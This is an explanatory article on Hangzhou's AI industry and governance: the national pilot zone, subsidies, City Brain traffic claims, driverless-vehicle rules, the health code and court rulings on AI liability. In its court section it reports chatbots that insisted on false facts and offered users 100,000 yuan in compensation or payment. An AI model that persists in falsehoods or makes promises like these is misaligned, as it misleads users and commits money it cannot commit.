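# Hangzhou: AI pilot zone, city policy, courts, DeepSeek and Alibaba

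## Hangzhou and its AI pilot zone

Hangzhou, a city of more than 12 million people southwest of Shanghai, is the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, started there in 1999 and is still based there. DeepSeek, a much smaller company whose AI models became known around the world in January 2025, also has its headquarters in the city. Both companies develop language models, the AI systems used in chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it.

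In October 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology made Hangzhou a national AI pilot zone, a city that tests AI policies and uses that other places may copy. Since then the city has supported the industry with subsidies, computing targets and local laws. Its strongest legal tool is the local regulation, a law passed by the standing committee of the city's People's Congress and approved by the province. Local regulations cannot override national law. Hangzhou has them for robots and driverless vehicles. The city and Alibaba also run City Brain, a data platform that began with traffic in 2016.

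### What the status means

The Ministry of Science and Technology set out the terms of the scheme in its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), dated 29 August. It defined a pilot zone as an area that carries out technology demonstrations, policy tests and social experiments with AI, so that other places can repeat what works. The ministry planned about 20 zones by 2023 and gave them all the same four tasks. They were to use AI in fields from manufacturing and farming to medicine and care for the elderly; try out policies on matters such as data protection, intellectual property, taxes and social security; build networks, computing centres and ways of releasing public data; and run long-term social experiments, keeping objective records of how AI affects people's behaviour, employment and incomes. Such records would help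 in judging the zones themselves, but the figures Hangzhou publicises are mostly for revenue, numbers of firms and computing power.

The ministry required applicant cities to have a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about 700 million dollars at the time) and related industries worth more than 20 billion yuan. They also needed universities or institutes with AI research teams, data and cloud-computing centres, an existing AI plan and a special fund for AI. The city wrote its own plan for the zone, the province reviewed it, and the ministry's experts assessed it.

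Hangzhou received its approval on 17 October 2019, together with Shenzhen, Hefei and Tianjin. According to *Hangzhou approved as pilot area for artificial intelligence* (2019), a notice on the city's website, the ministry asked Hangzhou to lead the digital transformation of Zhejiang and contribute to the integration of the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai. It also asked for more basic research, more work on key technologies and a better environment for AI companies. The notice gives no numerical targets for these goals. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the strengths that the ministry saw in Hangzhou: academic research, an industrial base and many settings for applying AI.

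It is less clear what the city got in return. In practice, the status is a mandate to experiment, mostly at the city's own expense. The ministry promised support through "policies and resources" but named no sum, and it told local governments to increase their own spending. CSET describes the benefits as financial support and favourable local regulations, from both central and local government. The guidelines do not exempt a zone from national law, give its city new lawmaking powers, or set a penalty for a zone that achieves little. Each December the city must write a report, which the province reviews and passes to the ministry, and the ministry evaluates the zone "in due course".

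Hangzhou holds a second title that is easy to confuse with this one. In February 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology chose the city for its own series of zones for the "innovation and application" of AI. Xinhua's *China supports establishment of five new national pilot zones for AI application* (2021) lists Hangzhou among five new zones, which brought the total to eight. The industry ministry made a narrower request than the science ministry, asking the city to extend the use of AI in urban management, manufacturing and finance. "Pilot zone" below always means the science ministry's 2019 scheme.

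### Subsidies, targets and a robot law

At a conference on 28 November 2019, officials announced a city plan for Hangzhou to lead all Chinese cities in AI technology and industry by 2023, according to *Hangzhou releases guidelines on boosting AI development*. They promised support for Zhejiang University, Westlake University and the research institute Zhejiang Lab, and cash awards of up to 10 million yuan for outstanding research teams. The city offered larger sums around the start of 2020. Dai reported in *Hangzhou dangles up to 30 million yuan in AI subsidies* that it would pay up to 30 million yuan per project for open AI platforms, computing hardware, core algorithms and operating systems. Hangzhou was competing with dozens of other Chinese cities that had released AI policies in the preceding year.

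By 2025 the city's support focused mainly on computing power. Its main tool is the computing voucher, a subsidy that pays part of a company's bill for rented computing. *China's tech hub unveils measures to boost innovation* describes vouchers as aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. On 4 June 2025 the city released an action plan centred on a voucher programme. Xinhua's *Hangzhou unveils plan to build AI innovation hub* (2025) puts the programme at 1 billion yuan over four years, with subsidies of up to 60% of what a firm spends on computing power and models. China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) gives a figure of 10 billion yuan for the same programme.

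The smaller figure, 1 billion yuan, is right. The draft plan that the city circulated for comment in April set aside 250 million yuan a year for vouchers (杭州市, 2025), which comes to 1 billion over four years. *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub*, on the city's own news site, also gives 1 billion. The larger figure is probably a translation error, since Chinese writes one billion as ten units of a hundred million.

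Under the draft, a city voucher covers up to 30% of a contract. A firm may add a national voucher, and the two together could cover up to 45% for computing on Chinese-made equipment but only 25% on foreign equipment, so the vouchers also steer customers to Chinese hardware. By June the city had raised the combined ceiling from 45% to 60%. The draft limited each company to 8 million yuan of city vouchers a year, with more possible for companies building large general-purpose models.

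In the city's draft, the June plan's grants of up to 50 million yuan were contributions to the cost of training a foundation model, a large model that serves as the base for many applications. To qualify, a developer had to own its core technology, register the model as national rules require and have an outside body rate its performance as internationally leading. Few companies anywhere could meet these conditions. The 100-billion-yuan "AI industry fund" in news reports is, in the draft, a target for the combined size of all industry funds that invest in AI. That total includes private and bank capital that the city hopes to attract, so it is not 100 billion yuan of public money.

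In the draft's short passage on safety, the city promised to explore an AI safety governance system that puts development first, with "observation" and "tolerance" periods during which regulators hold back from intervening in new technologies. It also promised standards for the security of data, algorithms, networks and content.

The June plan set a target of 50 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, the part suited to AI, by the end of 2025, up from 25. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications, per second. In February 2026 the city set its next goal at more than 70 EFLOPS, according to the news flash *Hangzhou* (2026). That goal is for "overall" computing power rather than only "intelligent" computing, so the increase from 50 to 70 may be smaller than it looks. In April 2026 officials announced that the city had reached 56 EFLOPS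 of intelligent computing.

Hangzhou's officials also said that its 56 EFLOPS was the second-largest capacity in China, according to *Hangzhou's AI computing power ranks 2nd in China* (2026), on the city's website. That is doubtful if it refers to capacity alone. 吴 (2026), in *全球大模型都出自哪些城市？*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, puts the inland city of Guiyang and its neighbouring district Gui'an at more than 176 EFLOPS, nearly all of it for AI. The two counts may use different measures, because a chip performs more operations per second when it works with less precise numbers, and Hangzhou's officials did not give the precision. An assessment published in Beijing in September gives some independent support for a high rank. It placed Hangzhou second among Chinese cities for AI computing, behind Beijing, as 吕 (2026) reported in *报告：北京、杭州、深圳位列中国人工智能算力城市排名前三*, but such a ranking can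 reflect more than the number of machines. China as a whole had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). Hangzhou's 56 would be between 2 and 3% of that.

In addition to its funding, Hangzhou now has a local regulation on embodied-intelligence robots, which are machines in which an AI system controls a physical body. It took effect in May 2026, and city officials call it the first of its kind in China. *Hangzhou's AI industry gains momentum* (2026) lists the regulation's five themes as innovation, infrastructure, industrial growth, applications and safety. Four of the five are about building up an industry, so the regulation is better understood as a law to promote the industry, with some safety provisions, than as a safety law. A national centre for testing robot applications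 also opened in the city in May.

Hangzhou's newest programme is for "one-person companies", in which a skilled individual builds a business with AI and few or no staff. *Hangzhou launches three-year AI entrepreneurship plan* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the city promised 1 billion yuan of "AI service vouchers" by 2028. An eligible company can receive up to 10 million yuan a year towards computing. The city hopes the programme will attract 5,000 fast-growing start-ups.

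### Did policy produce the companies?

City officials credit "strong policy innovation" with supporting Hangzhou's rapid growth in AI. CNA's *From robot dogs to AI doctors* (2026) makes a softer claim, that Hangzhou attracts talent with infrastructure for building quickly and room to think creatively. Policy plausibly helped, but the selection rules weaken the stronger claim that it created the companies. The science ministry gave pilot-zone status to cities where AI was already strong, so we would expect a pilot zone to have a strong AI industry even if the status did nothing.

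The dates are awkward too. Since early 2025 the Chinese press has celebrated six Hangzhou start-ups as the "six little dragons", or the "Six Tigers" in Xinhuanet's *With Core AI Revenue Surpassing 300 Billion Yuan* (2025). Five of them are older than the pilot zone:

- Manycore Tech (2011) makes software for designing interiors in three dimensions, and has begun to supply virtual rooms for training robots.
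- Game Science (2014) is a video game studio that began in Shenzhen. Its *Black Myth: Wukong* was an international hit in 2024. It is on the list for its success, not for AI.
- BrainCo (2015) began in the United States, where its founder Han Bicheng was a doctoral student at Harvard. It makes devices that read signals from the brain and nerves, among them artificial hands.
- Unitree (2016) builds four-legged and humanoid robots. Its humanoids performed in the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, the most-watched television show in China.
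- Deep Robotics (2017) grew out of robotics research at Zhejiang University and sells four-legged robots for inspecting power stations and similar sites.

The sixth company is DeepSeek. The October 2019 designation cannot have created the other five, which already existed, but it may have helped them grow. Earlier city or provincial programmes may have helped them start or drawn them to Hangzhou.

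Research provides a better case that government helped. Zhejiang University, a public institution and one of the strongest in China, trained founders and engineers for several of these companies. The provincial government, the university and Alibaba set up Zhejiang Lab in 2017, and it works on computing and on AI for science. In May 2025 a rocket launched the first 12 satellites of the lab's "Three-Body" constellation, which process data in space instead of sending all of it to the ground. Both institutions are older than the pilot zone and neither is mainly the city's work, so they are better evidence for decades of public spending on science than for vouchers and targets.

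It is hard to judge whether city policy helped start DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng, a graduate of Zhejiang University, founded the company in July 2023, nearly four years into the pilot zone, so policy could have played a part. But the money came from High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that Liang had co-founded and that uses computer models to trade. A fund with profits to spend and a founder who wanted to do AI research are enough to explain the company's start without any city programme. The city made its large offers later. Hangzhou's draft 2025 plan, written three months after DeepSeek's models had become famous, proposed building an open-source community around the models of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

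The same draft promises that officials will not disturb companies without cause and will respond whenever a company asks. If restraint was the policy, a company that grew with little state help might count as a success for it, and Liang did choose to stay in Hangzhou. But this argument in the city's favor would apply to almost any company that did well there, with or without subsidies, so it is hard to see what could count against it.

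In November 2026 the China Academy of Urban Planning and Design published a report that ranked Hangzhou first among Chinese cities for "landmark" AI models, with a share of 16%. 吴 explains that this is Hangzhou's share of the notable AI models worldwide in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI recorded 169 such models from January 2025 to September 2026, including 27 from Hangzhou, 24 from Beijing and 74 from the San Francisco Bay Area. The share does not measure the models' use or quality, and a company that releases many models raises its city's count. Yicai Global's *Chinese Cities Use Local Strengths to Play Leading Role* names Alibaba and DeepSeek as the best-known developers in Hangzhou.

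China had 60 models in that count, 9 of them from outside Hangzhou and Beijing. By March 2020 the science ministry had approved 11 zones, including Tianjin, Hefei, Chongqing and Xi'an. All had the same status and the same four tasks, but nine of the eleven had at most a handful of notable models between them, so the status alone does not produce leading model developers. Unlike most of the others, Hangzhou had Alibaba and a hedge fund whose owner wanted to build AI.

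The city's vouchers are worth 250 million yuan a year, about 0.05% of the 460 billion yuan in revenue that officials reported for its AI industry in April 2026. A 60% subsidy could still determine whether a start-up that rents all its computing survives. If the vouchers have a large effect, it will be among small companies. Citywide revenue would not show that effect, so measuring it would require comparing firms that received vouchers with similar firms that did not.

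### What the revenue figures count

Two official English-language reports give a 2024 figure of 570 billion yuan for Zhejiang's AI industry but differ on what it measures. *Hangzhou's AI industry booms, driving Zhejiang's growth* (2025) calls it profit, while China Daily's *Zhejiang cities accelerate AI development with tailored strategies* calls it output value. It cannot be profit, because Xinhuanet reported core AI revenue of just over 300 billion yuan for the province in roughly the first half of 2025, and an industry's profit cannot exceed its revenue. Both reports also say that Hangzhou companies earn over 70% of the province's AI profits, which may be how the two measures got mixed up.

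Two AI revenue figures are available for Hangzhou alone for the first half of 2026. In August, the city's website put "AI industry" revenue at 211.6 billion yuan, up 23.4% on a year earlier. On 7 September, the mayor, Du Xuliang, told a press conference in Beijing that "core AI industry" revenue was 270.5 billion yuan, up 26%, as 人民網's *浙江省杭州市、今年上半期のAI中核産業の売上高が2705億元に* (2026) reports. The core figure is 59 billion yuan larger, though one would expect the core of an industry to be smaller than the whole. Neither figure came with a definition.

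The numbers of firms differ as well. Officials cited 395 "major" AI enterprises in April, and the mayor cited 938 "core" ones in September. Perhaps the smaller totals exclude companies below a certain size, as Chinese industrial statistics often do, but this is a guess. The April report also described a medical AI model from Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, as one of the largest open-source systems of its kind.

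The mayor's figure and growth rate imply revenue of about 215 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, while the website's imply about 171 billion. If the 460 billion that officials reported in April was the total for 2025, the first half accounted for 47% of that year's revenue in the mayor's series and 37% in the website's. The mayor's split is more plausible, so the 270.5 billion probably comes from the same series as the 460 billion. If so, the city also beat its 2025 goal of 390 billion yuan, provided that it counted the same companies in the goal and the result. Both series show growth of more than 20% a year, which is the safer figure to use.

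## City Brain, driverless vehicles and surveillance

City Brain was in use on Hangzhou's streets three years before the city became an AI pilot zone, and most of the results people still quote come from the system's first two years.

### How City Brain changes a traffic light

City Brain relies mainly on data from phones running Amap, Alibaba's navigation app, and from traffic cameras at junctions. The phones give the position and speed of cars. The camera video goes to Alibaba's cloud, where image-recognition software counts vehicles, estimates their speed and the length of queues, and looks for accidents. According to Alibaba Cloud's product page, *City Brain*, the system analysed video from more than 3,000 Hangzhou cameras in real time, and the share of video in use rose from 11% to 100%.

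The software then works out which direction should get more green time. One method compares the speed of traffic before and after a junction, each as a share of the speed on an empty road. If cars approach the light at 30% of their empty-road speed and move at 80% beyond it, the light is holding traffic back and a longer green should help. If both figures are 30%, a longer green only sends cars into the next queue. The software makes this comparison for every direction, gives more weight to the busier ones, and divides up the green time while keeping the length of the whole cycle within a fixed range. It can also time neighbouring lights so that a car at normal speed meets one green after another. For an ambulance, it predicts the arrival time at each junction and turns the light green early enough to clear the queue.

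The system also alerts police to accidents and breakdowns. In 2017 it reported more than 500 incidents a day and was right 92% of the time, according to Yicai Global. If that means 92% of the reports were correct, police received about 40 false alarms a day. The figure does not cover accidents the cameras missed.

### Did traffic get faster?

The earliest result came from Xiaoshan, a district south of the Qiantang River, where a pilot started in September 2016. Wang Jian, who chaired Alibaba's technology committee, announced that traffic speeds had risen by 11% on roads with enough data and by 2 to 3% elsewhere. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported the figures in *Alibaba Cloud to use artificial intelligence to smooth Hangzhou traffic flow*. The pilot had run for only a few weeks and began just after the G20 summit, during which Hangzhou had strict traffic controls,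 so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which earlier period Alibaba used for comparison.

Alibaba Cloud later reported that speeds in Xiaoshan rose 15% on roads with automated signals and that drivers saved three minutes per trip. A 15% increase in speed cuts travel time by about 13%, so saving three minutes implies a trip of about 23 minutes, a believable length for a commute. This assumes the whole trip is on roads with automated signals, and since both figures come from Alibaba, their agreement is not independent support.

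Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that average speed on roads at 128 junctions rose 15.3% over a year. The same figure has also circulated as a fall in travel time for all trips in the city, but that is a much larger claim, and the version with 128 junctions is safer. Those junctions were a small part of the network. By September 2018 City Brain covered more than 1,300 traffic lights and 420 square kilometres, according to *Alibaba Cloud Launched ‘ET City Brain 2.0’ in Hangzhou* (2018) on Alizila, Alibaba's own news site.

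The evidence on ambulances is more convincing. *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (Li, 2018) reports that on 9 October 2018 an ambulance in Xiaoshan drove seven kilometres through 21 traffic lights in about 14 minutes, a trip that normally took nearly half an hour. This was a planned test at ten in the morning, and the police who ran it had an interest in its success. Still, green lights clearly speed up an ambulance, and Xiaoshan's police had run more than 60 such tests, which saved an average of seven minutes, or about half the journey. It would be useful to know how long drivers on the cross streets had to wait.

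The most famous result, Hangzhou's fall down a list of China's most congested cities, is the weakest. Simon Hu, then president of Alibaba Cloud, said the city had fallen from 5th to 57th. Li's article gives the city's own version, a fall from the top three to 48th. Hangzhou's rank depends on congestion in other cities as well as its own. The city had also limited new number plates since 2014 and opened new stretches of metro in 2017, and both would have reduced congestion without any AI.

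*Evaluating Urban Transportation Policies*, an economic study of Beijing, describes a deeper problem with before-and-after comparisons. Speed and traffic density affect each other, so a rise in speed may just mean that fewer cars were on the road. The study addressed this by using Beijing's driving restrictions, which changed the number of cars for reasons largely unrelated to the speed on any given road. Hangzhou's headline figures don't include traffic volumes. In 新华社's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), Shanghai's police report that AI signal timing around one hospital raised speeds by 13.2% while traffic grew by 14.9%. These are police figures too, but a drop in traffic cannot explain that gain. Across more than 1,200 Shanghai junctions, the gain was only 4.1%.

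Hangzhou could settle the question by dividing its junctions into clusters and drawing lots each week to decide which use City Brain's timings and which use the old ones. After a few months, researchers would compare whole journeys, traffic volumes and waits on side streets. Weather, holidays and new metro lines would affect both groups alike. The clusters would need to be large, because a faster junction can move the queue to the next one. Neither the city nor Alibaba seems to have published such a trial.

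Academic work has not filled the gap. Guo and Leong, in *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, conclude that traffic improved in the pilot corridors and that emergency vehicles arrived much sooner, but their study is a case study, not a controlled trial. They also find continuing problems with data governance, public trust and getting different systems to work together. Caprotti and Liu (2020), in *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city*, treat City Brain as an urban experiment that the company and the city produce together. On that view, Alibaba is more than a supplier, and both partners would have reason to be reluctant to commission a test that might embarrass them.

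City Brain probably sped up traffic somewhat on the roads it controlled, and almost certainly helped ambulances. Nobody outside the project can say how much of Hangzhou's improvement was due to it.

### From traffic to the rest of the city

By April 2020 City Brain covered 11 areas of city life, including law enforcement, tourism and health, according to *Hangzhou to support ‘city brain’ plan with legislation* (2020). The city had already issued one standard for managing the system and another for collecting, storing and sharing data safely, as *Hangzhou issues first regulatory standard on City Brain system* (2019) reports. A local regulation on City Brain has been in force since March 2021. It is titled as a law to "promote" the system's use in governing the city, so its main purpose, like that of the 2026 robot regulation, was to extend the technology.

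The province set some limits on data a year later. 林 (2022), in *不得强制收集生物识别信息重复验证*, reports that under Zhejiang's public data regulation, an agency that has checked someone's identity card may not also force them to give a fingerprint, iris or face scan. But the same regulation makes sharing data between agencies the default. By then the province had gathered 62 billion records.

City Brain's name appears less often in recent coverage of traffic, though its methods are widely used. In August 2026 a traffic engineer told an audience at the provincial science museum about signals that adjust to the flow of cars, and about cameras that reconstruct a vehicle's route and detect violations (翁 and 程, *当科学之夜遇上智能交通*, 2026). On 3 December, Amap presented a platform meant to coordinate unmanned vehicles on land, on water and in the air, alongside AI agents that help traffic officials find the cause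 of a jam, simulate a remedy and assess the result (陈, *一辆无人车送药品、饮料和生鲜*, 2026). These are plans for demonstration projects, so there are no results yet.

Fifteen police robots have also stood at busy junctions since May 2026. They direct traffic, answer tourists' questions and call out to people who step over the line, identifying them by the colour of their clothes. *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能* (骆 and 李, 2026) reports that the robots had given more than 230,000 warnings by mid-September. That is about 110 per robot per day, or one every five minutes of duty. The total doesn't show whether fewer people now break the rules.

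### The vehicle regulation

Hangzhou's lawmakers adopted a regulation on intelligent connected vehicles on 29 December 2023, and it took effect on 1 May 2024. The term covers cars with automated driving functions and "functional unmanned vehicles", which have no cabin and deliver parcels, patrol, sell goods or clean streets.

Under the regulation, a company that wants to test a vehicle on public roads submits a "safety self-declaration" to the city's economy and information technology bureau, stating which vehicle will drive, where, when and for what purpose. The bureau must have experts assess the declaration and must then confirm it jointly with other departments. Before moving on to riskier tests, a company must complete a set distance or time of easier testing without a serious traffic offence or an accident that its vehicle caused, and with human takeovers below a set rate. It must also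 report any software update that could affect how the vehicle performs.

After an accident, the operator must stop the vehicle and call the police. The vehicle must store data from at least the 90 seconds before the accident, including its position, driving mode and video from inside and outside. Police must receive this data within 24 hours. The operator then writes the technical analysis of the accident under the district police's guidance.

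Under Article 28, police divide responsibility according to how far each party's conduct contributed to the accident and how serious each party's fault was. China already used this rule for human drivers. It works less well when software is driving, because the article does not settle whose conduct counts. It could be the operator's, the manufacturer's or that of an employee watching on a screen.

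Article 27 is clearer about traffic offences. Police may penalise the driver or safety operator or, if there is neither, the vehicle's owner or manager. The regulation defines a safety operator as someone who can take control through the cloud, so an employee in a distant office could apparently be penalised instead of the company.

Under Article 31, a department or official who makes a mistake in supervising driverless vehicles will not receive a negative evaluation if they broke no legal prohibition or duty, followed proper procedure, worked diligently without personal gain, and acted to limit the damage. Such a rule is reasonable because, without it, an official who approves a vehicle that later crashes may lose a promotion, while one who refuses every application risks nothing. The conditions are also fairly strict. But the article makes approving a vehicle less risky for officials, and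 the regulation has no matching reward for an official who stops a dangerous one.

City officials call Hangzhou the first provincial capital to legislate for intelligent connected vehicles on its roads, and the first Chinese city to do so for low-speed unmanned vehicles, according to *Hangzhou releases regulations on ICVs* (2024). Both claims exclude Shenzhen, whose law on intelligent connected vehicles took effect in August 2022, because Shenzhen is not a provincial capital and its law dealt with cars. Shenzhen's law goes further on liability. If a fully driverless car is at fault in an accident, its owner or manager pays first and can then seek the money from the manufacturer. As a special economic zone, Shenzhen can depart from national law in ways that Hangzhou cannot.

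### A delivery robot's way onto the road

The city replaced its detailed procedures with new implementing rules in July 2025. Under these rules, an approved testing body must first drive a company's new model of delivery robot, for example, for at least 100 km on a closed site. It must also assess at least one in ten of the vehicles for the roads where the company wants to use them. Once the city confirms the company's self-declaration, the company can register up to 50 vehicles of that model. On the road, the vehicles may carry weights in place of cargo but may not make real deliveries.

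The company can apply for a commercial trial, which the rules call "innovative application", after 100 hours or 500 km of automated driving in the chosen area with no traffic offence and no accident that the vehicle caused. During the trial, the robot may deliver goods for money. To add more vehicles of the same type in the same area, the company needs a total of 1,200 hours or 10,000 km without an accident caused by the vehicle's technology. The city then checks a sample of the new vehicles and approves the batch.

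These distances are short. If the 1,200 hours are a total for the fleet, as the wording suggests, 50 robots need only 24 hours each. A clean record over 10,000 km doesn't prove very much either. A fleet that averaged one accident every 3,300 km would still have a 5% chance of completing 10,000 km without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). For the 500 km stage, the equivalent rate is one accident every 170 km. Delivery robots are slower and lighter than cars, so a lower standard is defensible. But the thresholds can only screen out plainly bad vehicles, so most of the evidence on safety has to come after approval.

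By May 2024 Hangzhou had issued 424 licences to 16 companies, which had driven more than 1.2 million km. The test area covered 3,474 square kilometres across eight urban districts and Tonglu county. More recent figures cover only parts of the city. Tonglu had put 62 delivery vehicles into use by November 2026, some of them moving parts between factory buildings (陈, *无人车开始给五金店补货了*, 2026). Yuhang district has four free self-driving bus lines, with 13 buses and just over 13,000 passengers in total (白, 韩 and 唐, *车路云一体化”2.0项目智慧场景落地 余杭自动驾驶公交线路“上新*, 2026). If that total goes back to the first line in 2023, the average is about a dozen passengers a day. Shenzhen is far ahead in deliveries, with 1,681 unmanned vehicles and 37 million orders by December 2026 (康, *深圳无人物流迈向规模化运营*, 2026).

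No crash by a Hangzhou delivery vehicle seems to have made national news. This is limited evidence that the vehicles are safe, because operators send their accident reports to the police and the economy bureau, and the rules do not require anyone to publish them. The city is allowed but not required to commission yearly public assessments of the operators.

Neolix, which makes driverless delivery vehicles, has operated in Hangzhou since 2023 and signed a deal in 2024 to put its headquarters and a production base in Tonglu. On 22 June 2026, one of its vehicles ran into a Tesla waiting at a light in Qingdao and pushed it into a truck. The Tesla's driver suffered a head injury. Neolix accepted full responsibility but had not been able to buy the compulsory insurance that every car carries, so it offered to pay through a general liability policy, according to *无人送货车导致连续追尾，带出太多问题* (熊, 2026). Hangzhou's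 regulation would not have closed this insurance gap, because it requires traffic insurance for cars but, for unmanned vehicles, requires only that the company be able to pay compensation.

A police officer in Henan province complained to 大河报, a newspaper there, that a driverless delivery vehicle kept moving forward on a green light while the officer was stopping traffic by hand so schoolchildren could cross. Hangzhou's 2025 rules require operators to follow police instructions in an emergency and to give the police a safety operator's contact details. An officer at a crossing could therefore call someone, but this could be too slow to stop a moving vehicle.

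### The health code

Cameras that measure traffic queues can also track individual cars. *Hangzhou to unlock door for smart traffic management* (2018), on the city's website, describes a network of cameras "watching every vehicle on the streets". Alibaba Cloud's page advertises searches for vehicles by image and video analysis that can "index the entire city" for public security. Lin and Wang argue in *Urban management in authoritarian China* that a central use of smart-city technology in the country is to strengthen law enforcement by combining information from separate sources.

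In February 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Hangzhou launched a health code in Alipay, Ant Group's payment app. Residents answered questions about their health and travel, and the system combined the answers with official records to give each person a coloured code. Green allowed people to move around, yellow meant seven days of quarantine at home, and red meant 14 (Zhao, *China's Health Code*, 2022). Shenzhen had a code by mid-February, and the rest of the country soon followed. *健康码* (张 and 马, 2023), a Peking University teaching case, credits the code's efficiency to its merging of many databases. Hangzhou later showed the code to visitors as one of City Brain's systems, alongside traffic management (*Residents gain better understanding of digital reform in Hangzhou*, 2021).

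In May 2020 the city's health commission proposed keeping the code after the pandemic and extending it to give each resident a health score from 0 to 100, based on medical records and habits such as exercise, sleep, smoking and drinking. Companies and neighbourhoods could have group scores. RADII's *Major Chinese City Pushes Back Against Widespread Facial Recognition* describes an "intense backlash" among residents, who were already uneasy about face scans after Guo Bing, a Hangzhou law lecturer, sued a wildlife park over them. Officials then said the score was only an idea, and the city did not introduce it.

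The case for a permanent code was that it worked, was already on people's phones, and could speed up hospital visits and give early warning of the next outbreak. But residents had accepted it in an emergency and for one purpose. A score for drinking and sleep has nothing to do with infection, and an employer or insurer would have obvious uses for it. *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* (Cong, 2021) examines the code as part of a wider shift towards governing through data.

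Events in another city later supported the critics. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, gave red health codes to more than 1,300 bank customers who posed no infection risk. Many were trying to recover frozen savings, and the red codes kept them from travelling to protest. The authorities punished five officials. China stopped requiring the code in most public places that December.

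### Hikvision and Dahua

Hangzhou is also home to Hikvision and Dahua, two of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras. In October 2019, for reasons unrelated to City Brain, the US Commerce Department put both on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying them with American technology without a licence. The department cited their role in the repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

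Both companies objected. Hikvision said that it respected human rights and had spent a year trying to address the US government's concerns, and Dahua said that the decision had no factual basis. It is well documented that both had won large police and government contracts in Xinjiang, but harder to establish what they knew about the use of their equipment. A lawyer whom Hikvision paid to review five of its projects there concluded that the company had not knowingly taken part in abuses through them. In December 2024 Hikvision disclosed that it was pulling out of the five projects.

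Other American restrictions are based on national security. The United States has barred federal agencies from buying the two companies' cameras since 2019, and in November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving their new models for sale. A federal appeals court largely upheld that ban in April 2024, but told the commission to narrow its definition of "critical infrastructure". In October 2025 the commission gave itself the power to restrict models it had already approved. Both companies were still on the Entity List at the end of 2025.

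## How Hangzhou's courts assign responsibility for AI

China has no general AI statute, so when an AI system causes harm, judges turn to the Civil Code and to older laws on copyright, competition and employment. Traffic accidents have their own rules, including those in Hangzhou's vehicle regulation. In most other disputes, Hangzhou's courts have had to work out who is responsible, often before courts elsewhere, because so many internet companies are based in the city.

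Several of these cases began in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which opened in August 2017 as China's first court for disputes that arise online, such as those over internet shopping, digital copyright and defamation. The parties file documents and attend hearings online. The losing side can appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, whose decision is normally final. Neither court's rulings bind judges elsewhere, because Chinese courts decide cases under statutes. Earlier judgments serve as guidance and carry more weight if the Supreme People's Court has selected them as examples.

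### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college. The reply described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 dollars) in compensation if it was wrong. Liang then pasted in admissions information from the college's website. The chatbot admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

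A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, and this one was not an isolated case. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a chatbot that offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poems and gave him a date for signing the contract.

Liang lost, and neither side appealed. The court announced the result on 29 December 2025 in a summary on its WeChat account, but the full judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers. The fullest account of the reasoning comes from People's Court Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese court system.

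The court first ruled that the chatbot's promise was not binding. Under Chinese law only people and organisations can make a binding commitment, so the chatbot could not make one for itself or as the company's agent. The judges also found that the promise did not count as the company's own, because the company had not used the chatbot to convey an offer or said that it would honour whatever the chatbot produced, and ordinary social and business habits gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated statement.

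These last points depend on the facts, so a court could decide differently in another case. A company that lets a chatbot handle refunds or bookings is arguably using it to convey the company's intentions, and customers have much better reason to believe what it says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, though it based the decision on negligence rather than breach of contract.

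### Service or product?

Next the court had to choose a standard of liability. Under fault-based liability, the general rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, a provider pays for harm only if it breached its duty of care by failing to take the precautions a court expects in the circumstances. China has a stricter rule for defective products, under which the manufacturer pays for the harm however careful it was. If a chatbot is a product, a user who suffers harm doesn't have to prove that the provider was careless.

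The judges held that generative AI is a service. China's 2023 rules on generative AI use that word, but this is a weak argument because the rules set out how regulators will supervise companies, and a label chosen for that purpose need not determine who pays for an injury. The court's other reasons are stronger. A general chatbot has no single purpose, and its provider has no practical way to inspect its quality in advance, as a factory can inspect a kettle. The information it produces is not usually dangerous in itself, and the provider has limited ability to foresee or control it. The court added that strict liability could hold back the industry.

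Xiao Wan, who heads the Internet Court's tribunal for cross-border trade, defended the choice in People's Court Daily, warning of a "chilling effect" if courts imposed heavy liability so early in the technology's development. But light liability leaves the losses with users, who know less about a model's weaknesses than its developer does and cannot spread the cost over millions of customers. The European Union has taken the opposite approach. Its new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product.

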